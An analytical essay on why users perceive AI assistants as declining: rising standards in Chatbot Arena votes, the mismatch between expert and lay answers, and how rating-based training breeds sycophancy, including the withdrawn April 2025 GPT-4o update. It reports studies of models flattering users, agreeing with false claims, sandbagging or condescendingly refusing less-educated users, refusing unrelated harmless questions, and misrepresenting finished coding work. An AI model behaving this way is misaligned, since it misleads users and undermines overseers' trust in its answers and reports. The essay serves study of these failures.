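A frozen model can still behave differently if the site changes the model's instructions or the maximum length of an answer. The researchers looked for signs of this in the answer lengths of 40 models, and only eight passed a strict test for stability. Some of the others may have failed because their estimates were noisy, but Llama 3 70B's answers grew by about 6% a month, even after the researchers allowed for the opponent, the length of the prompt and whether it was in English. Either people were asking for different things or the site had changed how it ran the model. When both models in a pair had stable answer lengths, "both are bad" still rose by 1.16 points a month, about two thirds of the main estimate.

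Rejections rose significantly for seventeen of eighteen frequently judged models, so anyone tracking each model separately would have concluded that seventeen had got worse. The researchers then estimated each month's drift from pairs that didn't include a given model, and subtracted it from that model's results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A change in the voters or their prompts would affect every model at once, which makes it a more plausible explanation for such a uniform pattern than a separate fault in each model.

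Changes to the website could also have affected every model at once. Its developers made 56 changes to the voting page, 11 of them substantial. The trend was 2.61 points a month when measured only within the periods between substantial changes, and 1.03 within the much shorter periods between consecutive changes of any size. Verdicts jumped by about 1.6 points on average at the substantial changes, but they jumped by as much on dates when nothing had happened. The "both are bad" button was only two days old when the data began, so some of the early rise might come from people getting used to it, but that can't explain why the trend was at least as steep in 2024.

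Factors other than users' standards can change these figures a lot. On 7 August 2024, a week before the data end, daily comparisons rose from about 5,800 to 7,500, and the share rated "both are bad" jumped by 8.7 points, as much as it normally rises in five months. Users' standards surely didn't rise that much in a day. It's more likely that new users arrived with different prompts. Leaving that week out lowers the overall estimate to 1.56 points a month.

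The trend was upward in all 28 versions of the analysis and statistically significant in 27. Its size is much less certain than its direction, since estimates ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month.

### Are people asking harder questions?

The most serious rival explanation is that users now ask for harder or different things. In the threshold model, a harder prompt lowers both q_a and q_b, which is again indistinguishable from a rise in r. It could also leave the stronger model's share unchanged.

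Arena's log contains no text, so the researchers could not compare the same prompt in 2023 and 2024. They did have each prompt's language, markers for code and maths, and seven difficulty labels that a language model assigned to every prompt using the same criteria. Adjusting for these lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. The trend was 1.30 on easy English prompts with a single question and answer, and it was positive in each of the seven most common languages, from 1.52 in Japanese to 3.75 in Korean.

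But these controls are fairly crude. Even combined with prompt length and the number of turns, they explain only about 2% of the variation in verdicts on the same pair. The researchers calculate that unrecorded features of the prompts would need to be 36 times as important as the recorded ones to account for the whole trend. But this assumes that recorded and unrecorded features together could explain no more than 2.6% of the variation. If they could explain 10%, the multiple would drop to 2.7. People who visit a site to compare models may also look for questions that models get wrong, and those questions have to get trickier as models improve. "How many times does the letter r appear in 'strawberry'?" could well pass for an easy English prompt, yet many models of 2024 got it wrong.

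Prompts on other services did change in this period. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 through WildChat, a free service that collects conversations for research. On a similarity score that approaches 1 when two collections of text are alike, random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other, while earlier and later prompts scored 0.54 on average. Seegmiller and Preum also read 30 pairs of prompts by hand and found that the later ones tended to be longer and more exacting. For example, an early user asked for sentences containing the word "impartial", while a later one specified a structure, a format and guidelines for writing image prompts. However, 30 pairs is a small sample, and a difference between earlier and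 later prompts doesn't necessarily mean that the later ones were harder.

Requests to an assistant can become more complex on average because new users join, even if existing users change little. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Across the service, message complexity, measured by sentence length, rose by about half, and simple factual lookups fell from 62% of requests to 49%. But individual users' messages became only 6–10% more complex, and most of the service-wide change came from new users who wrote differently from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson also warn that WildChat attracts unusually heavy and proficient users, so its prompts are a poor guide to what the public asks.

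If Arena's visitors behaved like Copilot's, harder prompts would better explain why newcomers were harsh than why individual voters grew harsher. But the two groups may have behaved differently, since people go to Arena to test models and open Copilot mostly to get something done. Habits can also loosen when a new model appears. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing had settled with the old model, but with the new one they varied it again, about as much as people do when they first try a chatbot. If they also tried more ambitious requests, which phrasing alone can't show, even a better model might have disappointed them.

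People also bring different kinds of problems to an assistant as they get used to it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied the full ChatGPT histories of 300 paid volunteers, from December 2022 to January 2026. The range of topics widened over time, and health and mental health came up considerably more often with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5. A person worried about a lump may be much harder to satisfy than one who wants a poem, and with good reason. However, the volunteers all had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so the study excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT and soon gave up.

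Harder requests don't always lead to worse results, though. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with more recent users. The longer-term users wrote prompts that took about 6% more schooling to understand, yet their conversations were about four percentage points more likely to succeed after adjusting for task, model and country. However, Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and the sample didn't include people who had been disappointed and left. The average prompt also became slightly simpler between November 2025 and February 2026, as more casual users arrived. These figures don't fit the idea that everyone keeps asking for more. A provider's long-term users could easily become more demanding while its average request gets easier.

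### Which complaints could this explain?

Even with these doubts, the Arena votes are good evidence that people can judge an unchanged model more harshly over time, but weaker evidence of why. The researchers had no record of which other assistants each voter had used. The average quality of models on Arena also rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily, such as press coverage of AI mistakes, could explain the votes equally well. The data end in August 2024. Assistants have become far more capable since then, and users' standards may have kept rising or levelled off.

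A vote of "both are bad" doesn't include a reason, either. The voter may have found an error, a refusal, a shallow answer or too much praise. The votes are therefore relevant to the general complaint that assistants are getting worse, but barely relevant to the complaint that they flatter people. Users may well become less tolerant of flattery with repetition too, but the Arena log can't be used to test this.

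Rising standards are a good explanation for slow, widespread discontent with a product that stays the same. But at 1.71 points a month, the share of rejected answers would rise by about 0.4 points in a week, which is far too slow to explain the burst of complaints after the GPT-5 release, or why many Claude Code users suddenly reported the same strange forgetfulness. Rising standards can also be reasonable. If a competitor's assistant starts catching a mistake that a user's current assistant misses, the current one becomes a worse choice, even though its answers are as good as before.

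## Why do experts find the answers too simple?

An assistant can disappoint an expert on her first day with it, even if the product hasn't changed and she has no better one to compare it with. According to the mismatch account, this happens because the provider designed the answers for a broad public, and she needs something different. The mismatch may be more than an inconvenience, because experiments on learning suggest that explanations people don't need can make them understand the material less well.

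### When explanations get in the way

Guidance that helps novices can hinder experts, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. *The expertise reversal effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres, Sweller and colleagues, 2003), a review, explains this by the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few things at once. A novice has to puzzle out every part of a difficult text, and an explanation saves her some of that work. An expert already has the relevant patterns in long-term memory, so reading the explanation and comparing it with what she knows takes up attention without teaching her anything new.

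Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2009), in *Expertise reversal effect in using explanatory notes for readers of Shakespearean text*, tested this with the speech in which Othello considers murdering his wife. They put a modern English explanation under each line. Twenty Sydney school pupils who barely knew the play read the speech, half with the notes and half without, and answered ten questions about it. The researchers repeated the experiment with 22 actors, directors, teachers and academics who worked on Shakespeare and had recently used *Othello*.

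| Readers | Measure | With notes | Without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Questions on details (out of 10) | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Pupils | Questions on the whole speech (out of 12) | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Pupils | Difficulty (1 is easiest, 9 is hardest) | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Experts | Questions on details (out of 10) | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Experts | Questions on the whole speech (out of 12) | 4.9 | 9.6 |
| Experts | Difficulty (1 is easiest, 9 is hardest) | 6.6 | 1.7 |

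On the whole speech, experts with notes scored slightly lower than pupils with notes. Professional Shakespeareans are unlikely to understand *Othello* less well than teenagers do, so the notes probably distracted them or put them off. Of the 11 experts who had notes, seven said they compared the notes with their own understanding, and seven said the notes interrupted their reading. An expert may feel talked down to when she gets a simple answer, and these scores suggest that it can also hurt her performance.

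The experiment probably exaggerates the harm an assistant would do. The experts could hardly avoid reading notes placed between the lines, but a database administrator can skip an assistant's paragraph on what a database is. The groups were also small, and other studies more often find a partial reversal, in which guidance clearly affects only novices or only experts.

Expertise is also specific to a task. In an earlier study, Kalyuga and colleagues trained technical apprentices until explanations that had once helped them began to hinder them. An ordinary user could change in the same way on one topic after a few weeks of practice, and a database expert may still need a beginner's explanation of tax law.

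### Choosing one default

As a made-up example, suppose that 80% of an assistant's users are laypeople and 20% are experts, and that they rate answers out of 10.

| Kind of answer | General users (80%) | Experts (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple for everyone | 8 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Detailed for everyone | 6 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Fitted to each group | 8 | 9 | 8.2 |

If the provider has to pick one default, the simple answer is the better choice. Each expert loses five points and each general user gains only two, but there are four times as many general users. The detailed answer would be the better default only if experts made up more than about 29% of users.

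A provider whose first customers were mostly programmers and researchers could therefore have good reason to switch to simpler answers as more of the public began using its product. With the ratings above, the switch would raise average satisfaction from 6.6 to 7.2 but lower the experts' rating from 9 to 4. Even if the model was as capable as before, the experts would be right that the company had dumbed the product down, and the company would still see its figures improve.

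After OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, it acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference", and it promised a choice of default personalities. But OpenAI was writing about tone, and a less flattering personality wouldn't necessarily give an expert a more detailed answer.

Laypeople also differ in how much they know. Oksa and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations of computing that assumed too much knowledge overwhelmed laypeople, while explanations that assumed too little didn't help them. The calculation also treats ratings as a measure of how useful an answer is. Ratings are misleading when a simple answer leaves out something important and the people who rate it 8 don't know enough to notice.

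### Simple wording and missing qualifications

An answer can be easy to read and still complete. A school pupil could follow the sentence "Researchers gave the drug to 60 men over 65 for six weeks, and their blood pressure fell more than with a dummy pill." The shorter sentence "The drug lowers blood pressure" also seems to cover women, younger men and people who take the drug for years. An expert might call both sentences simplified, but only the shorter one misleads people. It misleads laypeople more easily than experts, who would think to ask about the patients.

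When assistants summarise research, they often draw broader conclusions than the original text does. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and found that most of the models did this. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Peters told Healthcare in Europe that asking for accuracy made the summaries less reliable.

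The researchers also compared the models' summaries with human ones. They report that the models' summaries were nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations, but that figure, 4.85, is an odds ratio, which usually makes a difference sound larger than it is. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 35% of the models' summaries did. That is three and a half times as many, which is still a large gap. However, PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* points out that most of the texts were medical, that the study tried only a few prompts and that experts wrote the human summaries. People who write for the public may drop qualifications too.

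Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. This is a reason to test current assistants, but it doesn't show how they perform, because those newer models have since been replaced.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret unqualified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Such statements leave out how many people benefit and which ones. A scientist may fill in those limits herself, so a summary that seems acceptable to her could still mislead a patient.

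Misleading summaries need a different remedy from answers pitched at the wrong level. A provider could fix the level by giving only experts longer answers, but everyone else would still get the misleading summaries. A length limit like the one Anthropic briefly set in Claude Code could make the problem worse, because qualifiers such as "in men over 65" are easy to cut.

### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

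Assistants may also give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. In 2022, Perez and colleagues began each question with a short biography describing the user as either "very educated" or "very uneducated". They reported that models gave more wrong answers to the uneducated user, and called this sandbagging.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that Perez and colleagues used only one set of questions, tested models that weren't public, and didn't report results without a biography. Their own test used GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. On 817 questions designed to tempt a model into common misconceptions, all three were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with little education. On 1,000 science exam questions the effect was weaker, and GPT-4 showed no significant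 drop.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from a less educated user who wasn't a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users. In one, Claude said a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It had answered the same kind of question for other people, so it was withholding knowledge it had. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, though. Few people introduce themselves that way before asking a question.

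Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, failed to reproduce the effect. They gave six models 750 reasoning problems, and accuracy was on average 0.1% better with the "very uneducated" biography than with the "very educated" one. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. It may come from the questions, because a popular myth has a well-known wrong answer that a model might associate with an uneducated user, and a maths problem usually doesn't.

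These models are now outdated, and a later paper, *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the problem shrank as models improved. The researchers put a one-line description of the user before factual questions and told the model to answer objectively. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 41% of biomedical questions correctly when the user was described as having an advanced reading level, and 31% when the user was described as having a basic one. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 52% and 51% correctly.

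The newer model's score on very hard science questions fell from 55% to 49% when the description suggested that the user had a basic reading level. But this was one of 135 comparisons between a described user and no description, and about seven of those would look significant by chance if the descriptions had no effect. The change in style was more consistent. The model used simpler language for users who seemed to read at a lower level, which is sensible as long as the answer stays correct.

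More recent tests also find that models respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two small open models refused more often when a user said he was Black, and less often when the request was in African American English. That study is about race and dialect, so it can't settle the question about education. Neither model is comparable to the leading assistants of 2026. It's reasonable to expect a smaller effect in those assistants than in Claude 3 Opus, but that is a guess.

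This can't be the main reason experts complain, because the people who seem least expert get the worse answers. They may also be the least able to check those answers.

### Are experts better judges?

Experts notice errors that other people miss, so their complaints about accuracy should carry more weight. They aren't necessarily better at judging whether an answer suits a beginner. Before the *Othello* experiment, Oksa and colleagues had three specialists check the notes for accuracy. Two of the experts who then read them still disagreed with some of the interpretations, and one thought the notes lent dignity to a line he considered a stupid cliché. Another found them too narrow because they gave a single meaning where Shakespeare allows several. But the pupils learned more with the same notes, and a list of rival interpretations might well have confused them.

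Expertise is also narrow. A cardiologist may reject a summary of a heart trial because it leaves out the patients' ages, then accept an equally careless summary of a study on mortgages. She might conclude that the assistant is bad at medicine and good at economics, when all she has learned is that she knows more about medicine. Her complaint is sound, but she can't trust her satisfaction with the mortgage summary. If many users behave like this, expert complaints understate how often answers are wrong.

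A complaint that an answer explained too much is different because it may be entirely true for the expert without being evidence about anyone else.

### Can personalisation fix the mismatch?

In the example of the two groups, fitting answers to the user's level raised the average from 7.2 to 8.2. The assistant can do this only if it knows that level and can write for it.

Even a model that is told the reader's level of education may write for a different one. In *ELI-Why* (2025), people read explanations that GPT-4 had written for readers with different amounts of schooling and judged whom each one suited. At every level, they often judged that an explanation suited a different level from the intended one. Many explanations seemed to be for high school students, which the researchers attribute to a tendency to write for a lay reader. An expert who asked GPT-4 for a specialist's answer might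 still have got a layperson's. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

Adapting answers to the user's expertise doesn't help everyone. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people taking a timed test used either an ordinary assistant or one that adapted to their expertise. The adapted version got a higher average rating for helpfulness (3.08 against 2.84) but a lower one for being easy to understand (3.46 against 3.61). Experts thought the adapted version matched their level better, while non-experts thought the ordinary one did. The researchers suspect that the adapted answers still contained too much jargon for beginners and were too long for a timed test.

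An assistant that has to infer the user's level can also guess wrong. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that estimates expertise from the wording of a question and the rhythm of the user's typing. In its examples, asking for "everything" on a topic counts as a sign of unfamiliarity, and fluent typing with few corrections counts as a sign of proficiency. These clues are weak, since a historian might want everything on a treaty and an experienced surgeon might type badly. The researchers warn that mistakes could disadvantage people who interact in unusual ways.

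Personalisation would still help if the assistant made occasional mistakes. Suppose it misjudges 10% of each group and gives them the other group's answer. The average rating would be about 7.9, still well above the 7.2 for the simple default. The assistant would need to be right only about 62% of the time to beat that default. But the general users it mistook for experts, 8% of all users, would get answers they rate at 6 instead of 8. If the mistakes fell mostly on people who write in a second language, the higher average wouldn't show it.

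Personal information can also affect whether the model answers and whether its answer is correct. In one failure that Akpinar and colleagues report, a user described as a professional swimmer asked who invented the hovercraft, and the model refused to answer because the question seemed unrelated to swimming. Users whom the researchers described as senior specialists got more complex language, but they got fewer correct answers than those described as school students on two sets of general factual questions. The specialists did better on the hardest science questions.

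Giving an assistant personal information may also lead to more flattery. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that in open-ended conversations, models gave more emotional validation when they had personal information about the user. On factual questions, this information made little difference. When a user stated an opinion, accuracy on philosophy questions fell by about 14 percentage points without personal information and 15 with it, and eight of nine models showed no significant change in how often they agreed with wrong answers. An expert who describes her career to get deeper answers may therefore also get more reassurance, but the assistant probably won't give in to her much more often on facts.

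For now, the safest form of personalisation may be for users to state their level for each question. If a user writes "I've run PostgreSQL for ten years, so skip the basics", the assistant doesn't have to guess her level, and it doesn't have to treat her as an expert when she asks about tax. But she has to know which basics she can safely skip.

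## How does training make an assistant agreeable?

The usual explanation for why an assistant agrees with a false claim, such as that floating point stores 0.10 exactly, is the stage of training in which people rate answers. Writing for a broad public may explain why an assistant compares a database column to a filing cabinet, but it can't explain this kind of agreement, because the false answer is as bad for a beginner as for an expert.

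### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on her business plan. A candid reply points out that she has forgotten the cost of delivery, while a flattering one calls the plan promising and barely mentions costs. The candid reply has a quality of 0.8 and wins user approval of 0.5, and the flattering one has a quality of 0.6 and wins approval of 0.9. If ratings depend on both, then

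reward = quality + w × approval

where w is the weight that approval carries.

| Weight on approval (w) | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.83 | Candid |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | Equal |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 | Flattering |

The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 0.5. Nobody has to choose that weight deliberately, because it depends on who the raters are, what instructions they get, and whether they have time to check facts. A rater who knows nothing about delivery costs may judge the replies mostly by how they sound, which has the same effect as raising w.

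When w is 1, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. In the formula that reward models use, such a lead means that raters choose the flattering reply about 55% of the time. But training doesn't simply make the assistant flatter people 55% of the time. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, the developer maximises reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and the ideal result is

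new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes for reward. If the model flattered users in 20% of replies beforehand, a lead of 0.2 raises that to about 40% when β is 5, 65% when β is 10 and 93% when β is 20. If w were 0.4 instead, the candid reply would lead by 0.04, and training with β at 20 would cut flattery to about 10%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves more generally that training increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing replies are overrepresented among those that earn high rewards. The effect is small if the model almost never gives the false answer to begin with, since there is little to amplify. When training optimizes strongly for reward, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can increase agreement even if agreeing replies score worse on average.

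The strength of raters' preferences also matters. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth because its flattery is blatant. An ideal reward model would then score agreeing replies slightly lower on average than the alternatives, because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences. A developer could therefore limit flattery with a fairly small number of cases that raters firmly reject.

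### What do raters actually reward?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), the best-known test of this explanation, begins by showing that five assistants of the time were sycophantic. When a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to have written it.

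"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examines whether human preferences help explain why assistants are agreeable. It uses 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability that a reply was chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful replies.

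Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a simple correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing reply, because the correction came without an explanation and the researchers had picked the agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. Human raters, who couldn't look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The raters hadn't stated the false beliefs themselves, so at least some of their errors probably came from being persuaded rather than from wanting to hear that they were right.

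When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, assistants agreed less with wrong suggestions and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, it repeated more of the user's mistakes and its feedback became more biased towards what the user liked. Claude 2 already showed some sycophancy before that stage, so pretraining and fine-tuning probably contributed too.

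Later work supports the mechanism but suggests it applies less widely. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user hints at a wrong answer, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the top-scoring reply from more attempts made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. A model also agreed with users' errors more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

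Researchers at Meta did a larger study of the ratings themselves. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable replies were in three datasets: the Anthropic dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable |
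|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When two replies differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Often the user was right, so the agreement was deserved. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, people in Chatbot Arena still preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data, while in Community Alignment people preferred the less agreeable reply slightly more often.

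Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn it from them. That seems right, but a 59% preference is too large to dismiss, since training can turn a 55% preference into a strong habit. A model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right might also learn to agree with users who are wrong. The researchers raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the ratings to test it.

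The differences may arise partly from whether people rate replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people reward agreement more when they do, because a person who asks a question based on a mistake will probably still believe the mistake when she judges the answer. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, and its large margin on invalid moral claims fits this idea. But the datasets differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't settle whether the idea is right.

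Developers can also have a language model grade replies according to written criteria instead of using human raters, but this may still reward agreeableness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained versions of a small Llama model towards each value or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained towards the values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to increase wrongful agreement, and when they chose 20 values at random, some increased it and others reduced it. Still, the experiment shows how a developer who trains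 a model to be kind could unintentionally make it more agreeable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of this happening in a product. The company explained it in a short post that week, then in much more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

For each major update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI tests many small changes separately and then combines them. This update included changes to how it used user feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the business plan example, this would be like raising w, though OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights.

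A thumbs-down often means that something has gone wrong, so the ratings are useful. But a user may press thumbs-up as soon as she gets an encouraging reply about her business plan, months before she learns how much delivery will cost. In its first post, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The update did well in most checks before release. Results were generally good in offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. However, some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were partly about tone and style, and sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of their testing. OpenAI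 had no launch test for sycophancy either, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It released the update because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints soon followed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports that ChatGPT praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick" and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

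Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, thinks the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule its expert testers. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a flattering model should do well on such a test. The expert testers were a much smaller group and had only a vague feeling to report, but they were checking for something the training hadn't directly rewarded. Someone who reads dozens of replies can also notice that they all contain praise, while a user who gets one compliment may simply enjoy it.

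The testers' warning is easier to appreciate in hindsight, though. OpenAI didn't publish how many of them were uneasy, or how often similar worries before earlier launches had proved unfounded. A company that cancelled every release that felt slightly off might never release anything. It would be more practical to test whether the worry is justified, for example by giving the model weak business plans and counting how often it praises them.

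OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It said it would release some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback. Because it hadn't announced this update, it also promised to announce even subtle ones and describe their known limitations. As with Claude Code a year later, users had correctly noticed a change that the provider's tests had missed. But three months after OpenAI made these promises, Georgetown Law pointed out that the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification.

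### Do companies make assistants agreeable on purpose?

In a Georgetown Law brief, four former US government technologists criticize OpenAI on commercial grounds. They argue that AI companies have an incentive to make products people enjoy using, and that flattery is one way to do that. OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers in the preceding year, and the Financial Times reported that it had cut the time and resources for safety testing. OpenAI then rewarded the model for user approval and released the update despite the testers' doubts.

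These facts are compatible with several accusations. OpenAI may have intended the flattery because it expected a flattering assistant to keep more customers. It may have known that the update could make the assistant flatter users and accepted that risk to get better results. Or the flattery may have been an accident that nobody foresaw.

No public document shows that OpenAI intended the update to be sycophantic. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included a rule against sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update within days even though test users had liked it. Neither fact proves that the sycophancy was unintended, since a rule is easy to write and the company also had a business reason to withdraw an embarrassing product. According to Georgetown Law, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said that the company "didn't bake in enough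 nuance" when it used people's feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models there, said that the original system prompt had unintended effects. Both statements suggest a mistake, but as employees, Jang and McLaughlin had reason to describe it that way.

OpenAI's conduct comes closest to tolerating a risk it hadn't measured. Staff had discussed sycophancy and some testers were uneasy, but the company had no specific test that could have resolved the question before launch. The record therefore doesn't fit a pure accident very well. Tolerating the risk was a serious failing, but it is different from knowing that the update flattered people and releasing it anyway.

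Some of the brief's evidence is also rather indirect. The "superalignment" team that OpenAI dissolved in 2024 worked mainly on controlling future systems far more capable than people, so its loss doesn't explain why the company missed ChatGPT's flattery. The reported cuts to safety testing are more relevant, but the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, so spending longer on them might not have revealed the problem. Outsiders still can't tell from the company's two posts what OpenAI's staff wrote about sycophancy in internal messages and research before the launch, a question raised in the brief.

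The charge is stronger if it doesn't assume intent. If a company keeps releasing whichever version gets more approval and use, and agreeable versions do slightly better, its assistant will become more agreeable over time without anyone deciding that it should. The company would still be responsible, because it chose what to measure. Proving intent would require evidence such as an internal experiment showing that flattery kept people subscribed, followed by a decision to keep the flattery for that reason.

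### How sycophantic are current models?

Developers report some results in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, which defines sycophancy as excessive praise, agreement or contrition that the user didn't ask for. In about 4,000 automated investigations of each model, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. These scores are low, but they come without margins of error, and an average of 1.60 could mean that almost every conversation scored 1 or 2, or that one in fifteen scored 10 and the rest scored 1.

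Anthropic also reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. Training against agreement could easily make an assistant too discouraging. To limit this risk, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points only when a reply agrees with a false belief, and only enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. They haven't yet trained a model this way. The method also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

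OpenAI's reports make sycophancy harder to track. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), its system card for the ChatGPT models released in August, lists no section on sycophancy in its contents, though OpenAI may still test for it privately. In deliberately difficult conversations testing emotional reliance, the card reports that 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 98.9% for the previous ChatGPT model. OpenAI considered the two largely comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work on coding tasks four times as often as the newer Astra did. Encouraging emotional dependence and falsely claiming to have finished a job may both please users, but they are different from agreeing with users' mistakes.

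Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 models from several developers, using 3,298 messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement. Depending on the model, 0.18% to 47.88% of replies wrongly agreed, so asking how sycophantic "AI" is in general makes little sense. The messages were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't show how often the models wrongly agree in ordinary use. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

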